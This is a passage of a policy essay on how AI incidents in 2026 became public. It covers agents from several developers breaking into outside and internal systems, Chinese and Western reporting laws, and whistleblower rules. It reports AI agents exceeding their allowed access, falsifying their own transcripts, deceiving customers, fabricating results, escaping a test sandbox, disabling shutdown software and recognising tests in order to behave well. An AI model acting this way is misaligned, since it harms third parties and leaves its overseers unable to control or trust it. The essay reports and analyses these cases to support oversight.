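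According to Constantin's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI said that the agents' tasks had been benign. The company was still investigating on 15 September, according to Kovacs's *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (2026).

Kitts and colleagues said that OpenAI had never told RubyGems of its involvement. Willison (2026) saw two possible explanations. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own records, weeks after the Hugging Face breach, or it had found the attack and decided not to tell RubyGems. He thought both were bad. The two explanations would call for different remedies, but outsiders could not tell from the uploaded files which was true.

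The wiki discovery prompted the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to search its own sites. In October it announced that it had found edits, heavy traffic and some failed attempts at intrusion by OpenAI's agents.

### Who noticed, and who published

The table shows the delay between each event and its first public account. "Choice" means that no known law required whoever published the account to tell the public.

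| Country | Developer | First to notice | First to publish | Delay | Legal duty or choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | OpenAI (Hugging Face breach) | OpenAI staff saw early signs; Hugging Face detected the breach | Hugging Face, 16 July | 3 days after the breach ended; OpenAI's role took 5 more | Choice |
| US | Anthropic (three incidents) | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement | Anthropic, 30 July | Over 3 months for the earliest | Choice |
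| US | Anthropic (fourth incident) | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | Anthropic, 9 September | About 8 months | Choice |
| UK | Anthropic and OpenAI (models under test at AISI) | Members of the public saw harmful code; AISI found the cause | AISI, 4 August | 7 days after AISI's alert | Choice |
| US | Meta | Not disclosed in Meta's first statement | The Information, early August | Unknown | Choice, after a press report |
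| US | Google | Google knew by July | The Wall Street Journal, 18 September | About 4 months | Choice, after a reporter asked |
| US | OpenAI (RubyGems) | RubyGems, without knowing the source | RubyGems, 12 May; researchers named OpenAI on 11 September | 1 day for the attack, 4 months for the link to OpenAI | Choice |

On the same day as the Google story, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reached a similar conclusion about the sources of the public's information. It credited independent researchers, government testers, AI companies and the companies that agents had breached. The press also belongs on that list because of its reporting on Meta and Google.

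None of these failures became public through compulsory reporting, although several governments already had reporting laws. OpenAI notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but that notice did not inform the public. California officials said the breach did not meet their state's threshold for a report.

### Did openness work?

There is a good case that public disclosure worked in 2026. Between 16 July and 5 August, the public learned about incidents involving three leading developers and a government tester. Anthropic searched its files voluntarily, told victims who had noticed nothing, and then announced a fourth incident that made its first search look careless. Outside researchers accused one of the world's most powerful AI companies, by name, of an undisclosed attack and could publish their evidence. By contrast, DuPont employees knew about the chemical in Parkersburg's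 tap water for some 16 years before the town's water customers did.

Each disclosure also seems to have made the next one easier. A company that is alone in admitting to a break-in looks uniquely careless, but the same admission does less damage to its reputation after a rival has admitted to a worse one. In its July post, Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing and then listed several ways its own incidents differed, including that its models had not needed to find an unknown flaw to reach the internet. The timing was favorable for Anthropic, but if competition makes companies more candid, the public benefits whatever their motives.

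But the sequence depended on a victim with unusual skill. Hugging Face employs people who understand AI agents, it detected the intrusion, and it was willing to announce an embarrassing breach before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI's admission followed from its contact with Hugging Face. That admission led to Anthropic's search, which in turn led to the search for METR's records. If the agents had broken into one of the companies that noticed nothing, all four of Anthropic's incidents might still be undiscovered in its files.

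The channels therefore depended on one another. Once the first produced a disclosure, others soon did too, and before that the public heard almost nothing. At the end of June 2026, public reports gave little reason to think that models under test were breaking into other people's systems. But Anthropic's and Google's models had already done so by then, and OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, so the scarcity of reports in those six months was not evidence of safety.

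Google's case shows how far voluntary disclosure could be relied on. It had the information in July, at the moment when its rivals' announcements made an admission cheapest, and it still chose to say nothing. The consequences of being found out were mild. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) added to its headline that Google had kept the matter quiet for months, and a few unfriendly headlines are unlikely to change the calculation next time. (A newspaper did expose Google, which is also what one would hope for in an open society, but presumably only because somebody talked.)

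In a letter to Meta dated 7 August, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) argued that the country could not wait for a more serious incident before setting disclosure obligations for tests of advanced models.

On balance, the news spread so fast after mid-July because people were free to publish it, and it started then in large part because of luck in who the victim was. The table doesn't show whether an authoritarian country would have done worse, because all the developers in it are American and the one foreign tester is British.

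### Failures with no outside victim

Every case in the table left traces on a computer that belonged to someone other than the model's developer, which is probably why we know about most of them. We therefore cannot use the list to estimate how often a model does something alarming entirely inside its developer's systems.

OpenAI's report shows that its staff knew on 5 July that agents had seized control of an internal service. They repaired the service, privately told its maker about the flaw and resumed testing. If the agents had then stayed inside OpenAI's systems, the public might never have heard about the incident. On 19 July agents again broke into the company's infrastructure, and according to Sabin they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. OpenAI said this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The report included it for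 completeness and because the resulting alert had started OpenAI's investigation.

Anthropic's search, though enormous, might not have found an equivalent, because its first stage looked for public internet addresses and similar signs of outside access. A model could mislead the staff testing it, or quietly spoil an experiment, without going online.

We also cannot calculate a rate from the published numbers. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or one in 12. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, set very hard tasks and counted some fairly minor actions, whereas Anthropic was looking for break-ins across a much larger and more varied set of tests. Both results could be accurate, but neither measures how often models misbehave in a company's everyday internal work.

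Anthropic has said that it will set up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. If those criteria cover failures that stayed inside the company, outsiders will see a kind of incident that in 2026 they mostly learned about by accident, though Anthropic will still decide which incidents meet the criteria.

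## What can outsiders learn about AI failures in China?

Every developer that disclosed a break-in during 2026 was American, although Chinese companies also build some of the world's most capable models. Chinese law requires AI companies to report several kinds of failure, in some cases within an hour. But those reports go to the government, so people abroad have to rely on research papers, their own tests and what journalists can find.

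### What companies must report, and to whom

China's AI-specific rules are mostly about illegal content. Under Article 14 of the 2023 measures on generative AI, a company that discovers its service producing such content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The deep-synthesis provisions, which cover AI-generated and AI-altered media, contain a similar duty. Convergence Analysis, a research group, quotes the relevant articles in its comparison of Chinese, European and American rules, and none of them mentions a model escaping its developer's control. Illegal content in China includes some political speech, so a company could have to report a chatbot that insulted the country's leaders but not a model that lied to its testers.

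National measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025, impose a broader duty. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, wrote them to cover any organisation that runs a network or provides services through one, including AI developers. China Law Library's translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, defines an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or data and adversely affects the country, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, a human mistake or a software fault, so an AI agent that took down a company's servers would seem to qualify.

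The law firm Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* (2025) sets out four levels of severity, with these main thresholds:

| Level | People whose data leaked | Financial loss (yuan) | Must the company report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly serious | 100 million or more | 100 million or more | Yes |
| Serious | 10 million or more | 20 million or more | Yes |
| Major | 1 million or more | 5 million or more | Yes |
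| General | Fewer | Less | No |

An incident can also reach one of the upper levels by interrupting an important system or threatening national security.

Most AI companies would have four hours to report an incident to their provincial cyberspace office. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell their supervising agency and the police, and central government bodies have two. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) adds that financial companies may have only one hour, and that software flaws fall under the separate two-day rule. The time limit starts when the organisation discovers the incident, whereas under the SEC's and WHO's rules it starts after an assessment.

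The severity levels may give companies a reason to understate incidents, as the death thresholds did in Chinese coal mining. A provincial office has to pass an ordinary company's report to Beijing only if the incident is serious or particularly serious. A company that lost 10.2 million people's records could therefore try to keep its report within the province by reporting only 9.9 million. One check on this is a national hotline and website where anyone can report an incident.

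These measures would miss some of the most important AI failures. If a model tried to leave its test environment and failed, it would have caused no harm, so its developer would apparently not have to report the attempt. It is also unclear whether a developer must report damage its agent does to someone else's network, or whether only the victim must.

The measures do not require the CAC or the company to publish a report, and no public collection of such reports appears to exist. The public also sees little of what companies file before release. To register an AI service, a company submits a safety assessment of more than 100 pages, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. Companies have made more than 6,000 filings. The CAC periodically publishes a list of the services it has registered, but the list does not include the assessments' findings. Since July 2026, platforms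 that host companion chatbots with over 100,000 monthly users have also had to file a security assessment with their local CAC office, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven.

On paper, then, Chinese regulators had a right to be told about failures before many American regulators did. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades developers' safety practices, commended several practices that Chinese law requires. The index found no information about frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The Chinese developer Z.ai said in its survey response that it had specific contacts in government agencies and a 24-hour protocol for reaching them, but did not indicate how often it had used the protocol.

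### How many safety results do Chinese companies publish?

Chinese developers publish few safety results for particular models. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm could match published safety results to only 31 of them. For nine of these, or 1.1 percent of all releases, the results were available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure that the firm couldn't tie to a particular model.

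The count covers test results, and a company could publish excellent ones while hiding every accident. It also doesn't show how much testing companies do, because they may test in private. The filings with the CAC suggest that they do at least some private testing. The total of 857 releases averages about 95 per company in less than six years, so it must include many minor versions. A company that published a thorough report on its main model and nothing on ten small variants would score 9 percent.

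Nobody seems to have made the same count of American releases to compare with the 3.6 percent. The nearest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which found that five American developers had published and updated fuller safety frameworks, some of them without numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. A framework describes how a company intends to handle dangerous models in general, whereas SemiAnalysis looked for results on each model. The leading American companies usually publish a safety report with a flagship model, so they would probably do better in a count of flagships, though how much better is a guess.

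Published government-linked testing in China has also narrowed at times. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 that covered topics such as a model's "appeal for power". Its May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, a model's tendency to invent facts, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. CAICT still tests for more than hallucination. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a new round that includes an assessment of how autonomously AI writes code.

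### What Chinese researchers publish

Chinese scientists publish many unflattering findings about Chinese models. *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters investigation (Baptista and Chen, 2026), drew on more than 200 documents and interviews with a dozen experts and industry insiders. It identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits placed on them.

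In one of these studies, from March 2026, agents competed for a customer's contract in a simulation. Researchers from three universities in China and a Chinese security laboratory told each agent what its product could do and what the customer needed, then asked it to bid. Agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 made at least one false claim in 88 percent of sessions, and those running on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so in 84 percent. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. American models behaved similarly. In another study, 11 agents faced broken tools and missing files. Agents built on both countries' models guessed answers, simulated results or fabricated files instead of admitting they couldn't do the task.

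A database run by the organisation Concordia recorded a couple of Chinese AI safety papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. Few people abroad read this research. According to the same account, no American outlet covered the opening of a safety institute at a leading Chinese university, while a large Chinese technology company used an AI agent to read American discussions of AI safety every day.

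Some Chinese groups also name and criticise important companies. In October 2026 one group published independent tests of DeepSeek's latest model. The group found that the model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still exploit gaps in monitoring and disable software intended to shut it down (AsiaOne, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, 2026). DeepSeek is one of the most closely watched companies in China, so the authorities evidently tolerate some criticism of this kind.

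Most of these findings come from controlled experiments, many of them designed to provoke bad behaviour. They are good evidence of how Chinese models can fail, but not of whether a model has already failed by accident inside a company, because the researchers usually had no access to the company's logs.

### How Kimi K3 left a test environment

Outsiders can study an open-weight model without permission from its developer or the Chinese government. On 6 August 2026, Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity research firm, announced that Moonshot's flagship model, Kimi K3, had escaped a cybersecurity test environment. AISI, the British government's testing body, had developed the environment, but Frontier Security ran the test, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026) and a Bloomberg story in The Straits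 Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The model did not try to break into any other company's website. Neither Moonshot nor AISI immediately commented.

*Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the model's escape to GitHub, the code-sharing website, set off a dispute about whether the test environment had been set up properly. Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, blamed the model's lack of safeguards, which in his view made it "a very good hacking model". If the environment was set up badly, the model needed less skill to escape than it would have needed in a secure one, but it is still useful to know that it left the environment when it could.

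In late September, Baptista and Chen reported that they had found no evidence of Chinese-powered agents independently escaping to the wider internet. The Kimi K3 case seems to conflict with this. Perhaps they excluded it because a faulty test environment had made the escape possible, or because they considered reaching GitHub without attacking anyone too minor. The same ambiguity would affect any comparison of the number of escapes in each country, since several American incidents also began with a mistake in the test set-up.

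Governments also test Chinese models. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability and published the results on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI has also tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that Hugging Face used to investigate its own breach.

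Outside testing may become less informative. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising that they were being tested to doing so nearly as often as American ones. While reasoning through one scenario, DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted that it was probably fictional. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, testers can wrongly conclude that it is safe. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Beijing had been weighing controls on model weights, so the supply of open models may shrink too.

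### Failures that remain invisible

A downloaded model contains no usable record of what happened during its training and testing. If agents took control of an internal service at a Chinese developer, as they did at OpenAI, and the company repaired it without telling anyone outside, nobody could discover this by examining the finished model. The company might also be using a newer model internally that no outsider has seen.

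Models without public weights are harder to study. Outsiders can often send them questions through a website or a paid API, but the company can see the questions, change the model or block the account. Government systems are even harder to study. Incidents that involve state secrets follow separate reporting rules, so even the CAC's usual channels may not cover a failure at a military or intelligence agency. The Shanghai police leak became public because a thief had data to sell, but a malfunction in a police AI system might not give anyone a similar reason to reveal it.

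An agent that broke into a foreign company would be easier to detect, because the company would have its own logs. But the company might not be able to tell whose agent it was, just as RubyGems could not.

Stock market listings may also help outsiders learn about AI failures. According to CAISI, Z.ai became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Hong Kong law requires listed companies to disclose information that would probably move their share price, and a serious AI incident could qualify. However, the company would still have to decide that the incident was serious, and no AI incident has yet tested this rule.

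### Why have Chinese developers reported no break-ins?

The simplest explanation is that Chinese models were not yet good enough to cause many serious failures. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall in the joint British and American assessment, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, told reporters in September that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they encountered such cases.

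If the lack of known Chinese break-ins is due only to weaker models, it should end soon. CAC officials told a foreign diplomat in July that Kimi K3 was three to six months behind leading American models, Baptista and Chen report. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months. Most of the known American break-ins took place between April and July 2026, so Chinese equivalents should begin to appear between July 2026 and January 2027, or by April 2027 on the longer estimate. If none are reported by then, that would suggest a cause other than weaker models. Even now the explanation is incomplete, because some of the American incidents needed little skill. Anthropic's models reached real systems partly because somebody had connected their tests to the internet, and a weaker model could exploit the same mistake.

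Chinese companies may also run fewer of the tests in which such accidents happen, or examine the records less closely. Anthropic found its own incidents only once it had a reason to look. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have said that they regularly test their systems, but none of them answered Reuters' questions. SemiAnalysis's count is consistent with Chinese companies testing less, but equally consistent with them testing a great deal and publishing very little.

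Some Chinese officials may worry less about losing control of AI. The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes confidence that the state could pull the plug, shut down the internet and round up whoever was responsible. If executives share that confidence, they may see an escaped agent as a technical fault they have already fixed. But on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, said that models escaping from test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks". She did not say whether she meant American or Chinese companies.

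Fear of American sanctions gives companies another reason to keep quiet. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the main grievance visitors heard at Shanghai's AI conference in July was about export controls and the US entity list, which restricts what American suppliers can sell to named foreign companies. A Chinese company that admitted its AI agent had hacked an American company would give Washington an argument for adding it to the list. Southern African countries were similarly penalized for reporting Omicron. There is no direct evidence that sanctions have kept any Chinese AI company silent, but a company that kept quiet for this reason would be unlikely to say so.

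The record on other kinds of disaster makes censorship the most plausible explanation, but the evidence for it in AI is mostly indirect. Censors have allowed papers about deceptive agents and criticism of DeepSeek. They might treat a real accident more strictly, as they did the Tianjin explosion, because it would have victims and somebody to blame. China also lacks some of the people who exposed American failures. Baptista and Chen note that its AI companies have not faced the same public scrutiny or warnings from employees. An employee who saw an incident would have to weigh the risk of speaking without knowing whether any Chinese newspaper could print the story.

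Several of these explanations could be true at once, and for now they predict nearly the same thing. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Reuters that nobody outside knows whether China has had an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The weaker hacking scores are the best direct evidence for any of the explanations, so the silence before late 2026 does not prove a cover-up. Treating it as proof of safety would be a bigger mistake, because the public knew so little about American break-ins until July.

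### The Chinese case for telling the government first

Chinese officials reasonably argue that prompt incident reports let the authorities deal with an incident before the harm spreads. A CAC official made this case in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), a question-and-answer session about the new measures, and pointed out that the United States, the European Union, Australia and India also have compulsory reporting. Companies that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none, which is a form of safe harbour. Those that cause grave harm by reporting late or concealing an incident face heavier penalties.

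Han Kun's lawyers make the more practical argument to their clients that a company that reports early can get guidance from its regulator and avoid liability for delay. They advise companies to give incident reports a direct route to senior decision-makers and to require suppliers, by contract, to pass on news of incidents. Such a route might have helped OpenAI in June, when its responders' evidence did not reach its leaders.

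The system is also designed to be fast. If a serious incident hit a power company's network, the company would have an hour to report it, and the supervising agency would have another half-hour to tell the national authorities. Beijing should know within 90 minutes, whereas the planned American rule for critical infrastructure allows 72 hours. Fast reporting matters if an AI agent is still moving through other people's systems, but an early public announcement could help criminals copy the attack.

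The official also gave preventing "adverse social effects" as a reason for prompt reporting. That phrase could mean harms such as power cuts and stolen savings, but it could equally mean public alarm, and a government that wants to avoid alarm has a reason not to publish the reports. Strict reporting deadlines in coal mining did not keep false death tolls from reaching Beijing, and AI incidents may be easier to misreport because they may not involve any deaths.

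Confidential reporting could protect other Chinese developers if the CAC warned them promptly, and the CAC may be able to order all of them to search their records at once. Foreign developers with the same weakness would have to wait until the Chinese government decided to tell them. Anthropic, by contrast, could begin its search two days after OpenAI's public admission.

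## What must AI developers report, and does the public see it?

By the end of 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report some failures to a government office. As recently as July 2025, only China and the EU had compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Under these laws, as in China, the reports go to officials, who mostly don't have to publish them.

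### Three American states

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, covers "frontier" models, meaning those that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The law gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

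The report can be very short. The developer must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, state whether it involved internal use of the model, and add a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Officials may pass reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027, the office must instead produce a yearly summary that combines the incidents and leaves out names.

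A developer with yearly revenue above $500 million can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report, which is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. If executives expected the news to cost more than $1 million in lawsuits and lost customers, the fine alone would not persuade them to report, even if they were certain the state would find out. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

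New York passed its RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to align it with California's law, according to IAPP's *The New Frontier*. The act gives developers 72 hours to report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). It exempts universities and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

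Illinois followed in mid-2026 with nearly the same definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies one large difference, a yearly independent audit of big developers from 2028, which neither of the other states requires. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither applied to the incidents of 2026.

### Two duties in the European Union

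The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for models and for the systems that companies build with them. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to a national regulator.

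Article 55 doesn't set a deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice does. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, lists deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Under the code, developers must also report much more information than California requires. Their first report must describe the victims, the chain of events and the evidence of the model's role. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

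Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law from 2026, a defined group of providers now reports on high-risk systems directly to the AI Office instead of through national regulators, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The deadlines stayed the same. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a compliance guide, gives those for high-risk systems as 15 days in general, ten after a death and two for the gravest cases.

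| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public gets | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in an emergency | Yearly anonymous summary from 2027 | Up to $1 million |
| New York (from 2027) | Nearly the same | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report from that office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
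| Illinois (from 2027) | Nearly the same | 72 hours; 24 if life is in imminent danger | State emergency management agency | Audit reports from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU, general-purpose models | Death or other serious harm; serious cybersecurity breaches, in the Commission's reading | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | No duty to publish | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
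| EU, high-risk systems | Death or other serious harm | 2 to 15 days | National regulator, or the AI Office for some providers | No duty to publish | Administrative fines |

Only the European fine is likely to be big enough to worry a large company. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million.

### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

California already had a law on dangerous AI incidents when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but state officials said the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

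SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require physical harm or large-scale property damage. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Loss of control counts only when "causing death or bodily injury". Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law limits that term to dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, in a single incident. OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but they injured no one, so the incident does not meet the law's test for loss of control.

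The fourth kind, which comes closer, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Some of the agents falsified their own transcripts, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. They did so during an evaluation, but it was designed to test hacking rather than deception, so the exception may not have applied. However, the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The institute thinks no developer can judge this with confidence, and a company in doubt has an obvious reason to decide that it need not report.

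It is also unclear whether the law covered the unreleased model that did most of the damage. The institute notes that public data does not confirm whether the model's training passed the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. As developers learn to train models more efficiently, more of the dangerous ones may fall below that threshold.

An earlier draft of SB 53 might have covered the breach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written days before the final vote, lists changes that legislators made to satisfy opponents. One change narrowed some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This was reasonable in one respect, since a developer can tell more easily whether somebody has died than whether somebody nearly did. But the change removed many near misses from a law that legislators had intended as an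 early warning system.

Deadlines would not have made much difference. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day. If the incident had qualified, the European code would have required a report by 25 July and California by 4 August. A report would have been more useful earlier, when OpenAI's staff found on 5 July that agents controlled an internal service, but that had not hurt anyone either.

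### What OpenAI told the European Union

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, though it may not have had to. The Institute for Law & AI thinks serious harm to property is the only harm in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident that could plausibly apply to Hugging Face, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The definition fits general-purpose models badly because legislators wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose. They added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, without adapting the definition.

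The Commission has tried to fix this in its guidelines, which count "serious cybersecurity breaches" as serious incidents. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, does the same. Neither binds a court, so a developer that did not want to report such a breach could argue that the Act itself does not require it to.

OpenAI could also have argued that the incident fell outside the Act, because the Act mainly covers models on the European market and the model chiefly responsible was never released. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The institute argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act. The legal case for a report would have been considerably weaker if the unreleased model had acted alone.

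OpenAI's record with the AI Office is mixed. According to the institute, the company did not report its agents' attack on RubyGems, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The Commission told The Next Web (*OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*) that OpenAI did report agents that took over a German wiki, but outside researchers had discovered that case. OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face is some evidence that a large developer, already facing publicity, will tell a regulator more than the narrowest reading of the law requires. It is weak evidence that fear of penalties prompts reporting, because the Commission had no power to fine model developers until 2 August 2026.

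### Proposals to lower the threshold

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to request changes. The company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents.

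Its proposed definition is narrow, covering only conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose that organisation's confidential information. The Hugging Face breach fits well, and the word "could" might bring in some near misses. But the definition would leave out the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own internal service, because no third party was involved. The public is least likely to learn about such internal failures any other way.

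California's government has proposed going further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California on 18 November, announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent safety testing at every stage of a model's development, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations come from a state agency advised by four outside experts, and legislators would have to pass most of them before they became binding. It is unclear from the announcement whether the public would see more of the reports.

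The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would replace all three state laws on incident reporting and create a confidential channel for reports, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill.

### Whom the whistleblower clauses protect

An employee may know about an incident that the company has decided not to report. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who raises certain concerns, or using a contract to silence them. The employee may take these concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If the employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

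SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher probably qualifies, but a software engineer who comes across an alarming log may not. The concern must also involve either a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, so a danger that might kill ten people would not be enough on its own. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law, but it protects reports of lawbreaking, and an AI failure can be alarming without breaking any AI law, as the Hugging Face case showed.

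The clauses do not protect anyone who talks to a newspaper, or to an outside evaluator such as METR. That matters for the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, one of whom said he had heard the reason was how he communicated with METR. Even if all three were covered employees, a private nonprofit is not on the list of people they could safely tell. (They may have other legal claims, and OpenAI denies that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns.)

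Critics argue that legislators cut the most useful parts. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility for whistleblower protection and weakened the safeguards. The Assembly committee's list supports this, showing that contractors lost protection, although AI companies commonly use outside firms for testing, and the contractor Irregular ran many of the tests that went wrong in 2026. The same round of changes removed independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and made developers' assessments of risks from internal use confidential.

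Illinois has whistleblower clauses similar to California's. Both states require an anonymous internal reporting process with monthly updates to the employee, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes Illinois's process as an improvement on the one in California's SB 53. New York's act and the federal bill have no whistleblower clause. European law is broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors as well as employees. It also protects people who go to the press, usually after they have told the authorities and nothing has happened.

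### Most other countries require less

Schwab and colleagues looked for similar rules in places that have no frontier developer. Four of the five researchers belonged to a governance programme at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, and the fifth to The Future Society, a think tank. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 they searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, India, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. When a thorough search found no rule, they put their findings to an outside expert before recording a "confirmed absence", which distinguished jurisdictions without a rule from those that nobody had checked.

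Of the 105 records on serious-incident reporting, 78 were confirmed absences. A jurisdiction can have several records, so this does not mean that three-quarters of jurisdictions had no reporting duty. Eight had none at all, including Canada, Switzerland, Taiwan and South Africa. France and Germany had only the EU's rules, so half of the sample had no duty of its own.

Most of the 27 provisions found were weak. Nineteen stated no consequence for failing to report, and only three gave both a deadline and a consequence. Outside the EU, no developer had a binding duty to report a serious AI incident. Britain has one of the world's most active AI testing bodies, but its only provision aimed at developers is in a non-binding template. South Korea has passed binding rules for developers of general-purpose AI, yet its one reporting provision is in voluntary guidance for financial companies.

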